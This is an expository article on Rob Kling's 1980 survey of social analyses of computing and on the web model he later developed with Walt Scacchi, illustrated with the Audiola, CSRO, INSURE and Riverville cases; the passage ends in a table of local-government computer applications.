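# Rob Kling's "Social Analyses of Computing" and the web model of computing

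## The two perspectives in Kling's 1980 survey

*Social Analyses of Computing*, a review article by the computer scientist Rob Kling, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 1980. Kling reviewed empirical research on what happens when organizations take up computers, and he grouped the researchers by their assumptions about organizations. The group he called systems rationalists assume that the people in an organization broadly share its goals, and they judge computing mainly by its efficiency and effectiveness. Segmented institutionalists, his other group, see an organization as groups with differing interests, meanings and power. In *The Web of Computing* (1982), a long chapter, Kling and Walt Scacchi, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposed a "web model", which treats a computer system as part of the organization that builds, feeds and maintains it.

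Kling worked at the University of California, Irvine, in both the computer science department and a public policy research organization. Robbin and Day, in *On Rob Kling*, describe him as a critic of systems-rationalist theory. They find in his work, from very early on, an interest in the gap between what people claimed for computing and what researchers observed. So Kling, who named both camps, was not neutral between them.

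In the 1970s most computers belonged to organizations. Kling (2000) explained that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on organizations because they were the major sites of computerization. Several departments typically shared one large machine, which a data-processing department ran. Most of the work was keeping records of payroll, accounts and stock. Clerks keypunched the data, operators ran the programs at preset times, and many employees saw only the printed reports. Anyone who wanted a different report had to ask a programmer, and programmers were scarce throughout the decade.

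There were many forecasts of what computers would do to such places. According to AcaWiki's *Social Analyses of Computing*, a summary of the article on a wiki for academic papers, Kling defended such speculation because planners and decision-makers need some idea of the consequences. He objected to the belief that a forecast can be objective and independent of prior beliefs about society. He called that belief naive technological determinism, after the idea that a technology's features determine its social effects.

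Kling and Scacchi illustrate the habit with a forecast that faster data flows will lead to faster and better decisions. The speed of the data is a technical matter, but the decisions depend on managers who want accurate figures, agree on what the figures are for, and use them to decide. A forecaster who doesn't mention the managers is still assuming that they do these things. If two departments are fighting over one budget, faster data may only help both of them argue their case sooner.

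Kling's stated aim was to use existing empirical studies to assess how useful each perspective is. He began with studies from the 1950s and 1960s, then covered the research of the 1970s by topic: the adoption of computers, work life, operational problems, decision making, management control, organizational power, privacy, and the accountability of computer systems to the public.

Kling and Scacchi define a perspective as a collection of key concepts for analyzing the role of computing, within which an analyst can frame many specific theories. They give two rational theories of why a computing arrangement persists. In one, it lasts as long as its benefits exceed its operating costs. In the other, it lasts as long as it gives some benefit and any replacement would cost more to install and run. A study could refute either theory without refuting the perspective, so no single finding would decide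 between Kling's two perspectives.

### Systems rationalism

Starting from shared goals has considerable advantages. Whoever pays for a computer expects something from it, so it is fair to ask whether the payroll is now done faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. An analyst who can take the goals as given can also advise, before the computer arrives, on which tasks suit it, what it will cost and whom to train. According to AcaWiki, Kling found systems rationalists holistic and optimistic, with the computer user at the centre of their analyses. They attended to what he called the legitimate aspects of social life, such as economic efficiency and the workplace as managers officially represent it.

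He divided them into three groups. *Rational* analysts, including management scientists, treat the organization as a fairly well-defined machine with formal goals and approved means of reaching them. They see a computer application as a tool for meeting those goals. When something goes wrong, they break the trouble into separate problems and solve each by itself. Kling noted that they often put the interests of managers above those of subordinates.

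*Structural* analysts, as Kling and Scacchi describe them, see the organization as a noisy task system that adapts slowly. It pursues several goals at once, some of which may conflict, in an environment it cannot predict. Its members can absorb only so much information, so it develops standard operating procedures to spare them from making the same decisions repeatedly. Structural analysts ask which computing arrangements work under which conditions, rather than looking for one best way to use computers.

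Their treatment of delay shows why this is useful. Suppose an organization employs only as many programmers as it can keep constantly busy. A new request will then nearly always have to wait. Firefighters can respond at once because they spend much of their time idle, which makes them inefficient by the usual measure. A long wait for a new report may therefore be a direct result of running the programming staff efficiently, in which case no one is to blame.

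*Human-relations* analysts study the people who do the work, and hold that their satisfaction matters for efficiency. Kling probably put them in this camp because of that concern with efficiency. They may care a great deal about a clerk's boredom, but they argue that it matters because a bored clerk works badly. They do not suppose that the clerk and the manager want different things from the system.

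### Segmented institutionalism

Segmented institutionalists doubt that an organization's charter or job descriptions are a reliable guide to what people do all day or care about most. They therefore don't assume that the groups in an organization agree on goals, or could agree. They study the same subjects as the rationalists, along with what Kling called the illegitimate side of the workplace, including ambition and conflict, and a system's effects on people outside the firm. According to AcaWiki, they also rank individual agency and social equity above economic efficiency. Kling considered their openness about these values a strength, and he thought the rationalists who tried to keep their analyses "value free" were misguided.

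*Interactionists* study how people in an organization arrive at shared meanings, and how those meanings shape the organization's computing. Kling and Scacchi illustrate this with two kinds of specialist who share a computer. A data processor thinks responsible computing produces standard, predictable reports, and regards output that is immediately discarded as waste. A data analyst searches through hundreds of possible relationships to find a few that matter, and expects to discard most of the output. The two can therefore disagree about whether the same printouts show that someone has misused the computer. Hiring specialists who understand data analysis is a sensible remedy, but an interactionist would expect them to have the same disagreement with the data processors.

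Analysts of *organizational politics* see an organization as a set of groups struggling for control over valuable resources. Kling and Scacchi draw here on Danziger, who described data-processing staff as a "skill bureaucracy" that sets its own standards and guards its autonomy. To protect such a department, its manager may ignore an unfamiliar request, because failing at it would make the staff look incapable, or may hire people to meet it, so that nobody else in the organization starts offering computing. In this view, a trivial technical fault can also become urgent if it annoys someone powerful enough.

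Political analysts often think formal power, such as official control over a budget or a machine, means a great deal. Interactionists think it means relatively little by itself, because much depends on how people define the situation they are in.

Kling's third variant, *class politics*, covers Marxist analysts, who ask how technology furthers the exploitation of labor and whether it might instead liberate workers. They see the conflict as one between classes, so a quarrel between two departments of one firm interests them less than it would a political analyst.

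### The perspectives side by side

Kling summarized all six variants in a table near the start of the survey. Kling and Scacchi later printed a version that left out human relations and class politics. A condensed version of the table follows.

| | Rational | Structural | Interactionist | Organizational politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What technology is** | Equipment, an instrument | Equipment, an instrument | A "package" that forms a milieu | Equipment, an instrument |
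| **The social setting** | A unified organization with agreed goals | Formal units in a hierarchy | Groups with overlapping, shifting interests | Individuals and groups in positions, with their interests |
| **Why technologies spread** | They meet a need; a good technology "sells itself" | They fit the organization and its environment | They preserve meanings that matter to dominant actors | They serve specific interests |
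| **What good technology does** | Meets explicit goals efficiently and correctly | Helps the organization adapt to its environment | Spares meanings that matter to lower-level staff, the public and underdogs | Serves all legitimate parties and respects legitimate political process |

The rational and structural columns belong to systems rationalism, and the interactionist and political columns belong to segmented institutionalism. Views on the nature of technology do not follow this division. Political analysts, like the rationalists, regard the computer as an instrument, adding only that particular people wield it. Of the four groups, only the interactionists reject this view. They see computing as a "package", by which Kling meant the devices together with the skills, the organizational units that supply and maintain them, and people's beliefs about what computing is good for. Kling was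 siding with the interactionists when he argued that computing is not simply a tool, a claim on which the political analysts' arguments do not depend.

The perspectives differ more clearly in the last two rows. For a rational analyst, a technology's spread and its merit go together because people adopt what works. In the interactionist column, the two can be completely separate, because the technologies that win acceptance preserve the meanings of dominant actors, while a good technology protects those of people with little say. Similarly, in the political column, the technologies that win acceptance serve specific interests, while a good technology serves all legitimate ones. A segmented institutionalist can thus call a system both widely used and bad without contradiction, whereas a rational analyst would have to suppose that its buyers had made a mistake.

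Kling and Scacchi say that interactionist and political studies aim at accurate description, while rational and structural studies recommend arrangements. This fits a little awkwardly with their criteria for good technology, since every column has its own standard. The difference may be mostly one of habit. Rationalists write for a manager who is about to buy something, so they present their standard as advice. The political analyst's standard, a system that serves every legitimate party, is much harder to turn into advice about what to buy.

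### One inventory system, several readings

Kling closed the survey's opening part with the example of a manufacturing company introducing a new control system. Kling and Scacchi developed a similar case at length. Their firm, Audiola, is a composite of organizations they had studied. It makes audio equipment and employs 500 people. They warn that the case can't be used to test a model, but it can still show how the same facts can be interpreted differently.

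In 1974, Audiola faced price competition from Japan, and its senior industrial engineer wanted better control over an inventory of 12,000 parts. In 1975 the firm installed TRACKER, an inventory program sold by the manufacturer of the minicomputer it already owned. Over the next year, the accuracy of the inventory rose from 80 to 94 percent, the value of stock on hand fell by 20 percent, the firm cut five clerical positions, and the system paid for itself. In 1977 the firm rewrote it in DATAMAZE, the manufacturer's database language, to make new reports easier to produce.

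By 1979 profits had dropped sharply and labor had risen to 60 percent of product costs. A new senior industrial engineer extended TRACKER with a module that followed jobs across the shop floor and tracked labor costs. Many production supervisors resented it. Staff processed job tickets a day or two after a job had moved on, so production controllers went looking for work in places it had already left. Purchasing staff, who felt overloaded, were slow to update the lead times for parts. The controllers went back to scheduling by hand, which gave people even less reason to enter accurate data.

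A rational analyst would see the first few years as a textbook success, with a clear problem, a suitable tool and a measured benefit. Of the later years, the same analyst would say that Audiola had "people problems", that it was not exploiting the system's potential, and that better planning might have helped it avoid DATAMAZE. Kling and Scacchi accept all this as valid but think it misses the main problem. They do not supply a human-relations reading, but an analyst of that kind would presumably begin with the supervisors' resentment and ask whether anyone had consulted them about the module.

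On a structural reading, TRACKER's environment had changed faster than Audiola could adapt. New product lines had increased the inventory to 24,000 items. The computer was already the largest in its series. One recently hired programmer was building the module, working with undocumented software on an unfamiliar machine, and low salaries made it hard to find another. An analyst should expect delays from an organization in that position, even if everybody in it is competent.

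Interactionists would look at careers and symbols. Staff who had learned DATAMAZE used the experience to get better jobs elsewhere, and the engineer who had introduced TRACKER became vice president of manufacturing. The computer was also useful to Audiola partly for the impression it made. The firm showed private investors the striking graphics it produced from the engineers' analyses, as evidence that the firm could compete in video equipment.

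Political analysts would want to know who got to use the computer first. Analyses ordered by paying customers had top priority, as did payroll and accounts receivable at certain times of the week, and TRACKER came after them. Kling and Scacchi remark that giving the inventory system low priority looks foolish if Audiola simply wanted to maximize profit. It looks less foolish given that the firm was short of money and favored work that brought in revenue over work that saved money. In another reading that Kling and Scacchi do not give, a class analyst would probably start with the module's purpose, which was to help cut labor costs.

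These readings are compatible as descriptions, but they lead to different views of what to do next. A faster machine would have cost about $300,000, plus about $400,000 for reprogramming. A rational analyst would weigh that sum against the expected savings. A political analyst would suspect that the same groups would get priority on the new machine and that TRACKER would have to wait again.

Kling and Scacchi designed the Audiola case to favor the segmented institutionalists. They wrote its first half to fit the conventions of published success stories, leaving out conditions such as the firm's wealth and the supply of skilled staff. They acknowledge that those conditions can also matter when a computer is first introduced, so the case does not prove that rational analysis works for a system's early years and fails later.

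### Complementary perspectives and social scope

According to AcaWiki, Kling concluded that systems rationalism and segmented institutionalism are complementary, and argued that segmented institutionalism becomes the more powerful perspective as a study's focus broadens.

The reason is the assumption of shared goals. When one office uses a program to add up its own accounts, its members more or less agree on what they want from it, so an analyst who assumes agreement will be mostly right. TRACKER depended on purchasing, production and programming staff, who had different work and different bosses. Systems for electronic funds transfer are wider still. They join many banks to one another and to their customers, and no manager has the authority to set a goal for all of them. The wider the system, the more a study's results depend on an agreement that may not exist.

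Kling and Scacchi are more exact about when conflict matters. They expect it to be most salient when valued resources are limited or when no arrangement can satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and they think the second condition is more likely in systems of large "social scope", such as TRACKER. On their account, diverging interests, rather than scope itself, undermine the rationalist's assumption. Interests usually diverge more as the number of groups grows, but two people can fight bitterly over one terminal, and the many parties on a large network may all want much the same thing from it. Kling and Scacchi admit that they cannot say in advance where conflict over computing will be sharp, and that the research literature offers little help. Kling's claim about scope is therefore a sensible rule for choosing a perspective, but not a law that predicts the result of a particular study.

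According to AcaWiki's summary, Kling moved between units of analysis in the survey, from the single firm to the municipality, the industry and society at large. This suited a broad argument about assumptions, but he cautioned that individual studies should be explicit about their level of analysis. A finding that holds inside one insurance company may not hold across the insurance industry.

The claim also included a forecast. Microprocessors were just arriving, and Kling expected electronic mail, electronic funds transfer and "wired societies" to give computing a much broader reach. If he was right about both reach and scope, the perspective he favored would soon become more useful. Computing did reach more people, and by 2000 Kling could describe networked computers as part of daily life for a significant share of North Americans.

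The field was still small when Kling divided it into two perspectives. In an addendum, *Theoretical perspective in social analyses of computerization*, he dated the writing of the survey to 1979 and counted more than 200 scholarly books and articles on the social dimensions of computerization since then. He also noted several literature surveys and interesting work in Danish, French, German, Italian and Norwegian. He intended the addendum as a brief guide to some of this newer literature.

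The division shifted within two years. Kling and Scacchi dropped human relations and class politics from their chapter because they thought these influenced only small parts of the literature and were less useful for wide-ranging analyses. Their table still lists the structural perspective under systems rationalism, but the body of the chapter groups it with the interactionist and political perspectives as a suitable basis for a web model, and excludes only the formal-rational perspective. By then the main dividing line was whether an analyst could study a computer system apart from the organization around it, rather than agreement over goals.

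## The web model and the discrete-entity model

Kling and Scacchi introduce their two models with an example about traffic. A city plans a freeway from its center, through the suburbs, to a rural resort, and an analyst has to predict the effects. An analyst with a discrete-entity model assumes that the number of trips people want to make is fixed, so the added capacity should reduce congestion on the existing highways. An analyst with a web model looks at what happened after earlier highway projects and considers that a faster road may encourage trips people would not otherwise have made. Total travel could then rise, while the rush-hour drive takes about as long as before.

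So far the web analyst has only looked at a larger transport system, as a good engineer might. An analyst with political interests would also ask whose land the freeway crosses, whose it avoids, and who supports or opposes it.

Kling and Scacchi had drawn this contrast three years earlier, under other names, in *Recurrent dilemmas of computer use in complex organizations* (1979). They noted that people usually speak of the computer as a problem-solving tool, and agreed that in this narrow sense computers had succeeded. Organizations could do more complex calculations, handle larger sets of data and reach data in distant places. On the tool model, an analyst can understand how people use a device by concentrating on the device. The alternative was the "package", a word they used in the same broad sense as the interactionists in Kling's survey.

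Whether an analyst views computing as a tool or a package affects what they count as a cost. In *Metaphors of Instrumental Computer Use*, a 1980 working paper, J. Conery associated the tool view with the direct costs of hardware and software, and the package view with all costs, including social ones. Conery found support for the package view in two research laboratories that used computers to collect data. Gasser and Scacchi applied both terms to personal computers in *Toward a social framework for understanding personal computing*. They argued that an analyst who asks only whether a personal computer suits the task will miss much of what usually happens when people adopt one.

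For the 1982 chapter, Kling and Scacchi sharpened the definitions and changed the labels to "discrete-entity" and "web", which they thought better reflected the differences. "Package" was perhaps a poor word for something an analyst can't separate from its surroundings, since a package is also a thing one buys and carries away. *Observational Studies of Computing Work Practices*, a later set of slides by Scacchi, still lists "embedded socio-technical package" among the chapter's key findings.

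### The five paired assumptions

Each model consists of five assumptions, and each assumption has a counterpart in the other model.

| | Discrete-entity model | Web model |
|---|---|---|
| **What a computing resource is** | A particular piece of equipment, application or technique; a socially neutral tool whose benefits, costs and skill requirements an analyst can largely identify | An ensemble of equipment, applications and techniques, which may also carry strong social meanings; an analyst can identify its benefits, costs and skill requirements only in part |
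| **The role of infrastructure** | Critical, but neutral and separable from the technology; "human factors" are organizational problems, apart from technical ones | Critical, and not necessarily neutral; where it is large and complex, the computer system is a form of social organization, with no separate "human factor" |
| **Control over infrastructure** | The organization has ample resources for all its computing at once, of adequate quality and available when needed | Resources are limited, and some belong to other departments or lie outside the organization |
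| **Independence from context** | An analyst can study the resource apart from other computing resources and from social arrangements | The costs and benefits depend on both |
| **Formal goals, procedures and system features** | A good guide to what the organization does and how people use the system | A fair-to-poor guide |

Both columns list infrastructure as critical, so a discrete-entity analyst may take training and documentation very seriously. Discrete-entity and web analysts differ over whether a manager can handle this work as a separate job and count on having the means to do it.

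The assumption of ample resources looks like a caricature, since hardly any manager would agree with it. Kling and Scacchi acknowledge that discrete-entity analysts do not state their assumptions about infrastructure. They infer these assumptions from what textbooks on management information systems leave out, such as labor shortages and the difficulty of coordinating groups in different departments. An omission is weak evidence of what an author believes, because the author may have wanted a short book. It is better evidence of what the advice assumes, because a reader who follows a book that never mentions shortages will probably plan as if there were none.

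Few real analyses fit either model completely. A specialist who studies how a database program burdens a computer's operating system considers only the technical context. Kling and Scacchi would place that study much closer to the discrete-entity model.

### Simplicity and its price

A discrete-entity analyst begins by asking what equipment an organization has. The analyst can then assess each item separately and add up the results, using only selected technical and economic facts. Change is also easy to describe, because either a better "box" replaces a worse one, as the car replaced the horse, or the organization adds a new box to those it already has. Kling and Scacchi call the first logic direct substitution and the second incremental aggregation.

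Kling and Scacchi accept that the discrete-entity model can describe the results of many simple experiments in which only the technology varies. It also works well for the successful early years of TRACKER, the inventory program at their composite firm, Audiola. Equipment and trained people were available when Audiola needed them, so an analyst could have taken them for granted without error.

A web analyst begins by asking what people do in the organization, which takes much longer to answer. For example, an urban planner working out what a new shopping center will cost the city can use a computer program for the arithmetic, but still has to agree with developers and colleagues on what the problem is, find records scattered among several departments, negotiate for computer time and decipher the manuals. To understand how the planner uses the program, the analyst has to learn about all of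 this and the money, staff and politics behind it. Kling and Scacchi say that the additional data sometimes produce important surprises, but that whether they do is an empirical matter. An analyst could therefore do all the extra work and reach the same conclusion as a discrete-entity analysis.

Web analysts also need to decide how far their analysis should extend. Kling (1987), in *The social dimensions of computerization*, recommended drawing "large" social boundaries around a computing resource, wide enough to include outside organizations that supply staff, equipment, income or legitimacy. These boundaries often do not follow the organization chart, and they can differ between two organizations that use the same technology, so an analyst who has mapped one firm would have to redo much of the mapping at the next.

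The work of a web analysis should lead to better predictions. According to Kling and Scacchi, discrete-entity analysts tend to overestimate a system's value and underestimate its cost and the time it will take, because all three depend on context that the analysts leave out. The error may not matter much for a person who balances a checkbook on a pocket calculator. Kling and Scacchi expect the web model to be worth the trouble when a system needs close cooperation between several diverse groups, and they think three departments of one firm can be enough. In their view, a discrete-entity model indicates what may happen in the best circumstances, while a web model is better suited to judging what is likely.

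### A vocabulary for the web model

Kling and Scacchi use Audiola, which they built for teaching, to introduce the terms a web analyst needs.

A *line of work* is what a person does in a job, as opposed to what the job description lists. Audiola's purchasing agents saw their line of work as negotiating purchases, rather than updating the lead times in TRACKER (how long each part takes to arrive). As a result, some orders went out too early, and others went out so late that the firm paid more for parts or ran short of them.

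The equivalent term for an organization is *going concern*, which Kling and Scacchi take from the sociologist Everett Hughes. It refers to the overlapping and sometimes conflicting activities that give enough people a reason to keep the organization going. An elementary school teaches children, but it also looks after them during the day, employs teachers and buys textbooks. Besides making audio equipment, Audiola sold engineering analyses and courted investors.

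*Infrastructure* means the resources that support a computer service, and what it includes depends on the user and what they are using. For a purchasing agent who uses a printed report, it includes the computer, the database language DATAMAZE and the programmers. A programmer who maintains TRACKER uses the computer and DATAMAZE directly, and relies on manuals, trade journals, consultants and outside courses. Organizations often overlook the costs of infrastructure. For example, their accounts almost never list the hours that users spend learning a new system as a cost of computing.

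Groups that depend on one another to produce a given service form its *production lattice*. At Audiola, production schedulers used a list of parts that were running short. Clerks who might work in another department keypunched the data from purchasing, receiving and the stockroom, a programmer maintained the software, and an operator ran it. If the list arrived three days late with obvious errors, the people who would have to meet about it would roughly make up the lattice. Kling and Scacchi point out that readers credit the computer when the list is on time and correct, but blame "people" when it is wrong. A web analyst counts the lattice as part of the computer system in both cases.

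Finally, *macrostructures* are conditions outside the computer-using unit that constrain it. Audiola paid all its technical staff on one scale, so the data-processing department could not offer programmers more. The scale caused no trouble in hiring electrical engineers, who were eager to join a firm known for innovation in audio, but programmers were scarcer and found the work at Audiola routine.

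### Five propositions and Audiola's decline

By 1979 TRACKER was in trouble, and many of the people who understood it had left. A discrete-entity analyst would have expected the production staff to manage better than they had with paper, because TRACKER had replaced manual records and the firm had then added terminals, DATAMAZE and the shop-floor module. Kling and Scacchi attribute many of Audiola's difficulties to its market, and use five propositions to explain why its computing also went wrong.

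In the web model, computing services are specialized, even when the computer is not. Staff who run routine data processing develop skills and procedures for that work, and handle other requests poorly. In 1976 Kling and colleagues studied computing in 42 local governments, and Kling looked at the urban planners in eight of them. The planners in two cities never asked the municipal data-processing organization for analytical work. Of the planners in the other six cities, only those in St. Louis received adequate service, and the rest turned to outsiders such as universities. Six cities are a small sample, but five failures are more than one would expect if suitable equipment were enough to ensure good service. Audiola had used its computer for financial records before it bought TRACKER, and its programmers were still busy with financial programs in 1979. The one programmer working on the new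 module refused all requests for new reports, even though DATAMAZE was supposed to make reports easier to produce.

An organization's past commitments also constrain its later choices. Discrete-entity analysts may regret past decisions, but they think an organization should choose according to its current needs. Kling and Scacchi compare this to zero-base budgeting, in which a department justifies its whole budget from scratch each time. Even if COPICS, a rival program from IBM, had been technically better than TRACKER, Audiola would have needed a new machine and new programs to use it, its staff would have had to start again, and it could have sold its old computer for only about $35,000. Commitments can also be useful. Audiola found it easier to add DATAMAZE once its staff had some experience with TRACKER.

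Kling and Scacchi expect people to choose for narrow reasons, often to do with their own department or career. They cite Andrew Pettigrew's 1973 study of a British manufacturer that gave little weight to profits when it selected new computer equipment. At Audiola, the woman who had argued for adopting DATAMAZE was among those whose experience with it led to better jobs elsewhere. She may have argued in good faith, since in 1977 it was reasonable to expect that the firm would have the programmers and machine capacity to support DATAMAZE. But Audiola still had to live with the language after she left.

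In this case, macrostructures shape local computing mainly through the labor market. Datacrunch, which made Audiola's computer, was a minor manufacturer, and local colleges taught programming on better-known machines. Audiola therefore had to hire people with experience of other equipment and wait 6 to 18 months for them to master its own. DATAMAZE made the problem worse because it ran only on Datacrunch computers.

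Kling and Scacchi give a larger example from Seymour Goodman's work on Soviet computing. Other analysts had argued that better components, such as magnetic disks, would greatly improve what the Soviet Union could do. Goodman looked at how the economy worked. The military had priority for materials and talent, and organizations in different sectors had few links, although good software depends on close contact between developers and users. He concluded that better disks could not make up for these problems. The Soviet Union had done markedly better with hardware than with software support, as his explanation would predict.

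The remaining proposition is that computing systems evolve through *fitting and packaging*. Designers make assumptions about the place where others will use an innovation, such as that users will be eager and the computer will have time to spare. The recipients then adjust both the innovation and their own routines until the two more or less fit. They can stop fitting later even if nobody changes the program. Audiola was now introducing a new series of audio products every two years, so TRACKER had more parts to process and ran more slowly. Programmers had meanwhile extended it from a coherent system with three main files into a loose collection of programs with six. The new module relied on an engineer's estimates of assembly times, but new workers and new products kept the line slower than estimated. Production staff used some reports as planned, corrected others by hand and ignored the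 rest. Kling and Scacchi therefore refuse to call TRACKER either a success or a failure.

The propositions overlap a good deal. The shortage of DATAMAZE programmers results from both the labor market and an earlier commitment, which someone made with her own career in mind. Kling and Scacchi do not try to estimate how much each contributed, and they could not have done so because the firm is a composite. The propositions are more useful as a list of things to investigate before buying a system like TRACKER.

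### How the distinctions of 1980 and 1982 are related

The 1982 chapter divides analysts by their view of the computer, whereas the survey divided them by whether they assumed shared goals. The two divisions match only partly when systems rationalists are paired with discrete-entity models and segmented institutionalists with web models.

Structural analysts are the clearest exception among systems rationalists. They expect delays, scarce staff and poor communication in any organization, and they can expect the same problems in its computing. When they do, they are using a web model. Formal-rational analysts can't use this model, because they rely on the official goals, procedures and system features that a web analyst distrusts.

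There are also exceptions in the other direction. A political analyst may see an organization as a battleground and the computer as merely a weapon, whose internal design reflects no political decisions. Kling and Scacchi class this as a discrete-entity analysis, however much conflict it describes. They also class as discrete-entity a structural analysis that treats the organization as a noisy communication system and the computer as a reliable cure for the noise, and cite a 1973 article by Herbert Simon as an example.

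This does not fit well with the table they carried over from the survey, in which both structural and political analysts treat technology as an instrument. Anyone who followed either column strictly would end up with a discrete-entity model. The web model seems to be the interactionists' idea of the package, in a form that the other two groups can use without accepting interactionist beliefs about organizations.

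The choice of model also doesn't depend on whether an analyst likes computers. Some analysts predict that computers will help decision makers sift through large amounts of data, while others predict that computers will overload them with it. Both groups are using a discrete-entity model if they ignore how people in the organization actually work with the data. Kling and Scacchi give James Rule's study of surveillance as a pessimistic example and Hiltz and Turoff's hopes for the social benefits of computing as an optimistic one. They add that people use discrete-entity analysis more often to promote new computing than to argue against it. This is plausible because leaving out the infrastructure usually lowers the estimated cost.

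## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

Because Audiola is a composite, Kling and Scacchi took their evidence from two real organizations, which they called CSRO and INSURE. CSRO was a university research institute with a staff of about 60, and INSURE was an insurance company with about 1,100 people at its central office. Between 1977 and 1979, Scacchi observed people at work in both places and held structured interviews with more than 30 participants in each. He wanted to know how computing fitted into their routine work and how they started or responded to changes in it.

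Both organizations had money and advanced equipment. If good technology were enough to bring good results, it should have done so there.

### Technical capability and its results

In 1974, CSRO bought a large interactive computer that could serve more than 50 people at once. It added a second processor in 1976, doubled the memory about a year later, and at some point also doubled the disk storage. A discrete-entity analyst would expect each purchase to relieve some congestion.

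The second processor helped less than the staff had hoped. They estimated that the computer's operating system now used 35 percent more of its capacity on overhead, and they blamed a shortage of memory, which nobody had seen as a limit before the upgrade. The processor's value therefore depended on the memory, which is evidence against assessing each component separately. But a careful engineer could have found the problem without studying the institute's staff.

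The researchers' behavior was harder to predict from a specification. They had been running large programs at night and on weekends to avoid the daytime load. When the processor and memory improved, many moved back to office hours, and within a few months the system was congested again. People filled the new disks so quickly that managers disconnected some of them to keep storage in reserve. Between 1975 and 1979, the number of regular users doubled and total processor use rose sixfold, while the peak load stayed about the same.

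These figures suggest that the upgrades attracted more use, much as a freeway attracts new trips. Waits did not get shorter, but the average user was consuming about three times as much computing, so the upgrades were of some use. Participants in every project told Scacchi that the system helped their research, though this is their opinion and not a measure of what they produced.

CSRO's office programs also had effects that nobody had planned. One program, ARCHIVE, removed a user's least recently used files when the user ran out of disk space. Researchers sometimes returned from a conference to find that incoming mail had filled their space and ARCHIVE had removed files they needed, which took a full day to get back. The electronic bulletin board, however, worked much as planned and drew few complaints, so a discrete-entity model would probably have been good enough for it.

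INSURE had used computers since 1955 and spent about $4.5 million on them in 1978, or 7 percent of its operating budget. Its most important computing resource was a "master file" of policy records on more than 400,000 insured people. Some of the programs that worked on this file dated from the firm's first-generation computer, a Univac II, and in 1971 INSURE began to replace them. It bought a file-management package and spent three years and over $2 million making it compatible with the existing systems. The staff then used the package mostly to build new applications, so many of the old programs remained. In 1975 the firm adopted a database management system to make the master file easier to restructure and trained most of its programmers to use it, but three years later only three applications ran on it.

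Meanwhile, two specialists kept the Univac programs going. The only documentation for some programs was a printout of the code, four or five years old, with a few penciled comments. Other programmers refused to learn the old machine language because no other employer wanted it. The two who knew it had an agreement with their supervisor to receive training and spend at least half their time on modern systems. When someone requested a change to an old program, the staff usually left its core alone and wrote new code around it, and managers recognized that replacing the old programs was becoming increasingly expensive.

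The staff told Kling and Scacchi that progress with the database system was slow mainly because the old programs were reliable and the firm's policy was to maintain working systems before developing new ones. Both reasons are rational and fit the theory that a computing arrangement lasts as long as it gives some benefit and a replacement would cost more. INSURE therefore doesn't refute rational analysis, but the theory doesn't explain why the replacement cost so much, which had a lot to do with what programmers wanted from their careers. In any case, the database system's technical merits were a poor guide to how soon people would use it.

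Most of the city planners in the study of 42 local governments received poor service, which is evidence from less privileged places. Planners in New Orleans and Newton developed their own applications and took them to universities, and some planners used models that state governments ran. These planners seem to have done better with organizations whose staff were used to such work. But Kling and Scacchi don't compare the cities' machines, so inferior equipment may explain some of the poor service.

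According to AcaWiki's summary of Kling's survey, Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, a colleague at Irvine, tested whether the tool view or the package view better explained why organizations have trouble with computers. They found that organizations make policies in response to problems they have already had, but that these policies don't prevent new kinds of problems. New kinds were more likely in technically and socially complex settings. Kling and Kraemer took this as support for the package view, but it is only partial support, because anyone who thinks of computers as tools would also expect more trouble with complicated ones.

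Kling's survey contradicts some of the gloomy forecasts about computing along with the hopeful ones. Computers helped some police forces deal more efficiently with minor offenses, but the extra cases then clogged already overloaded courts. Some structural analysts had argued that computers would let managers monitor their employees better, but Kling found no strong evidence that this was common among police detectives or accountants. People had already kept manual records of such work, and managers used computers as one of many ways to organize it.

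### Efficiency, influence and legitimacy

Kling's best-known evidence that a computer can be valuable for reasons other than efficiency came from a welfare system. *Automating a service bureaucracy* (Kling, 1977) described how a city of 170,000 people, which he called Riverville, tried to coordinate about 150 public and private agencies. Its Urban Management Information System (UMIS) recorded which services staff referred each client to and which ones the client received. According to the project's documents, UMIS would track families through the agencies, eliminate duplicate records and increase control over welfare funds.

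Kling visited in the fall of 1974, consulted city employees and social workers at agencies outside the city government, and compared what he learned with the project's documents. He considered this method much weaker than following the city over several years or comparing it with a similar one. He could find no staff report on conditions before UMIS and no specific targets, such as how much duplicate paperwork it should remove. He warned that ambitious projects usually deliver less than their publicity promises, so a comparison with the documents would tend to make UMIS look bad.

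UMIS had a gap in its coverage because the state welfare department, which received about 20 percent of the referrals from the city's neighborhood service centers, didn't take part. The city therefore could not reliably follow those clients after they were referred.

Kling concluded in *Automated Welfare Client-Tracking and Service Integration* (1978) that the main effect of the system, UMIS, was to make the agencies more attractive to their funders rather than more efficient internally. He attributed this to the system's technical features together with the demands on agencies and caseworkers. Kling and Scacchi later added that UMIS was an important tool for bargaining with federal auditors and the federal department that funded welfare programs, and that having the system mattered more than using it.

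This is good evidence that a system can be worth having even if it does little for efficiency, but weaker evidence about why Riverville wanted the system. The mayor elected in 1971 had found it hard to learn what the city spent on welfare and who benefited. An earlier automated system counted rats killed and clients served in the same way, and when he saw a total of 500, he remarked that he had thought steak was expensive. He then argued for faster reporting. It seems likely that he sincerely wanted to control costs, and that the value of UMIS in attracting funds became clear later.

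Legitimacy is again prominent in the survey's research on decision making. According to AcaWiki, organizations used only a small share of their computing for decisions, and sometimes used computing because it convinced important people that the organization was deciding carefully. Managers often turned to computer models only when the results justified a decision they had already made. The people who built the models were politically useful because they seemed objective. Kling also reported that computerized figures could impress auditors, who could not examine the code behind them.

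Researchers in both camps reported changes in power. Whisler, whom Kling placed among the systems rationalists, found in 1970 that automation had centralized decisions in insurance firms. In municipal governments, researchers found that influence had moved from elected councils to top administrators and the staff who controlled the data. Managers and designers had not necessarily intended these changes, so a shift in power after a computer arrives is not enough to show that someone bought it to gain power.

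In a larger study, *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) examined what local governments chose to computerize. They used questionnaires mailed to the computing managers of more than 700 cities and counties, about 80 percent of whom replied. Kraemer and Kling listed 264 applications that at least one local government had used. They classified each by whether it served citizens directly or supported administration, and by how much control it gave over the public or over government employees. If local governments had chosen applications at random, the mix of types they chose would have roughly matched the mix in the full list.

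| Type of application | Share of the 264 applications | Share of cities' applications |
|---|---|---|
| Direct service, high control (e.g. traffic tickets) | 20% | about 20% |
| Direct service, low control (e.g. library circulation) | 19% | 10% |
| Administration, high control (e.g. expenditure control) | 21% | 19% |
| Administration, low control (e.g. payroll) | 40% | 51% |

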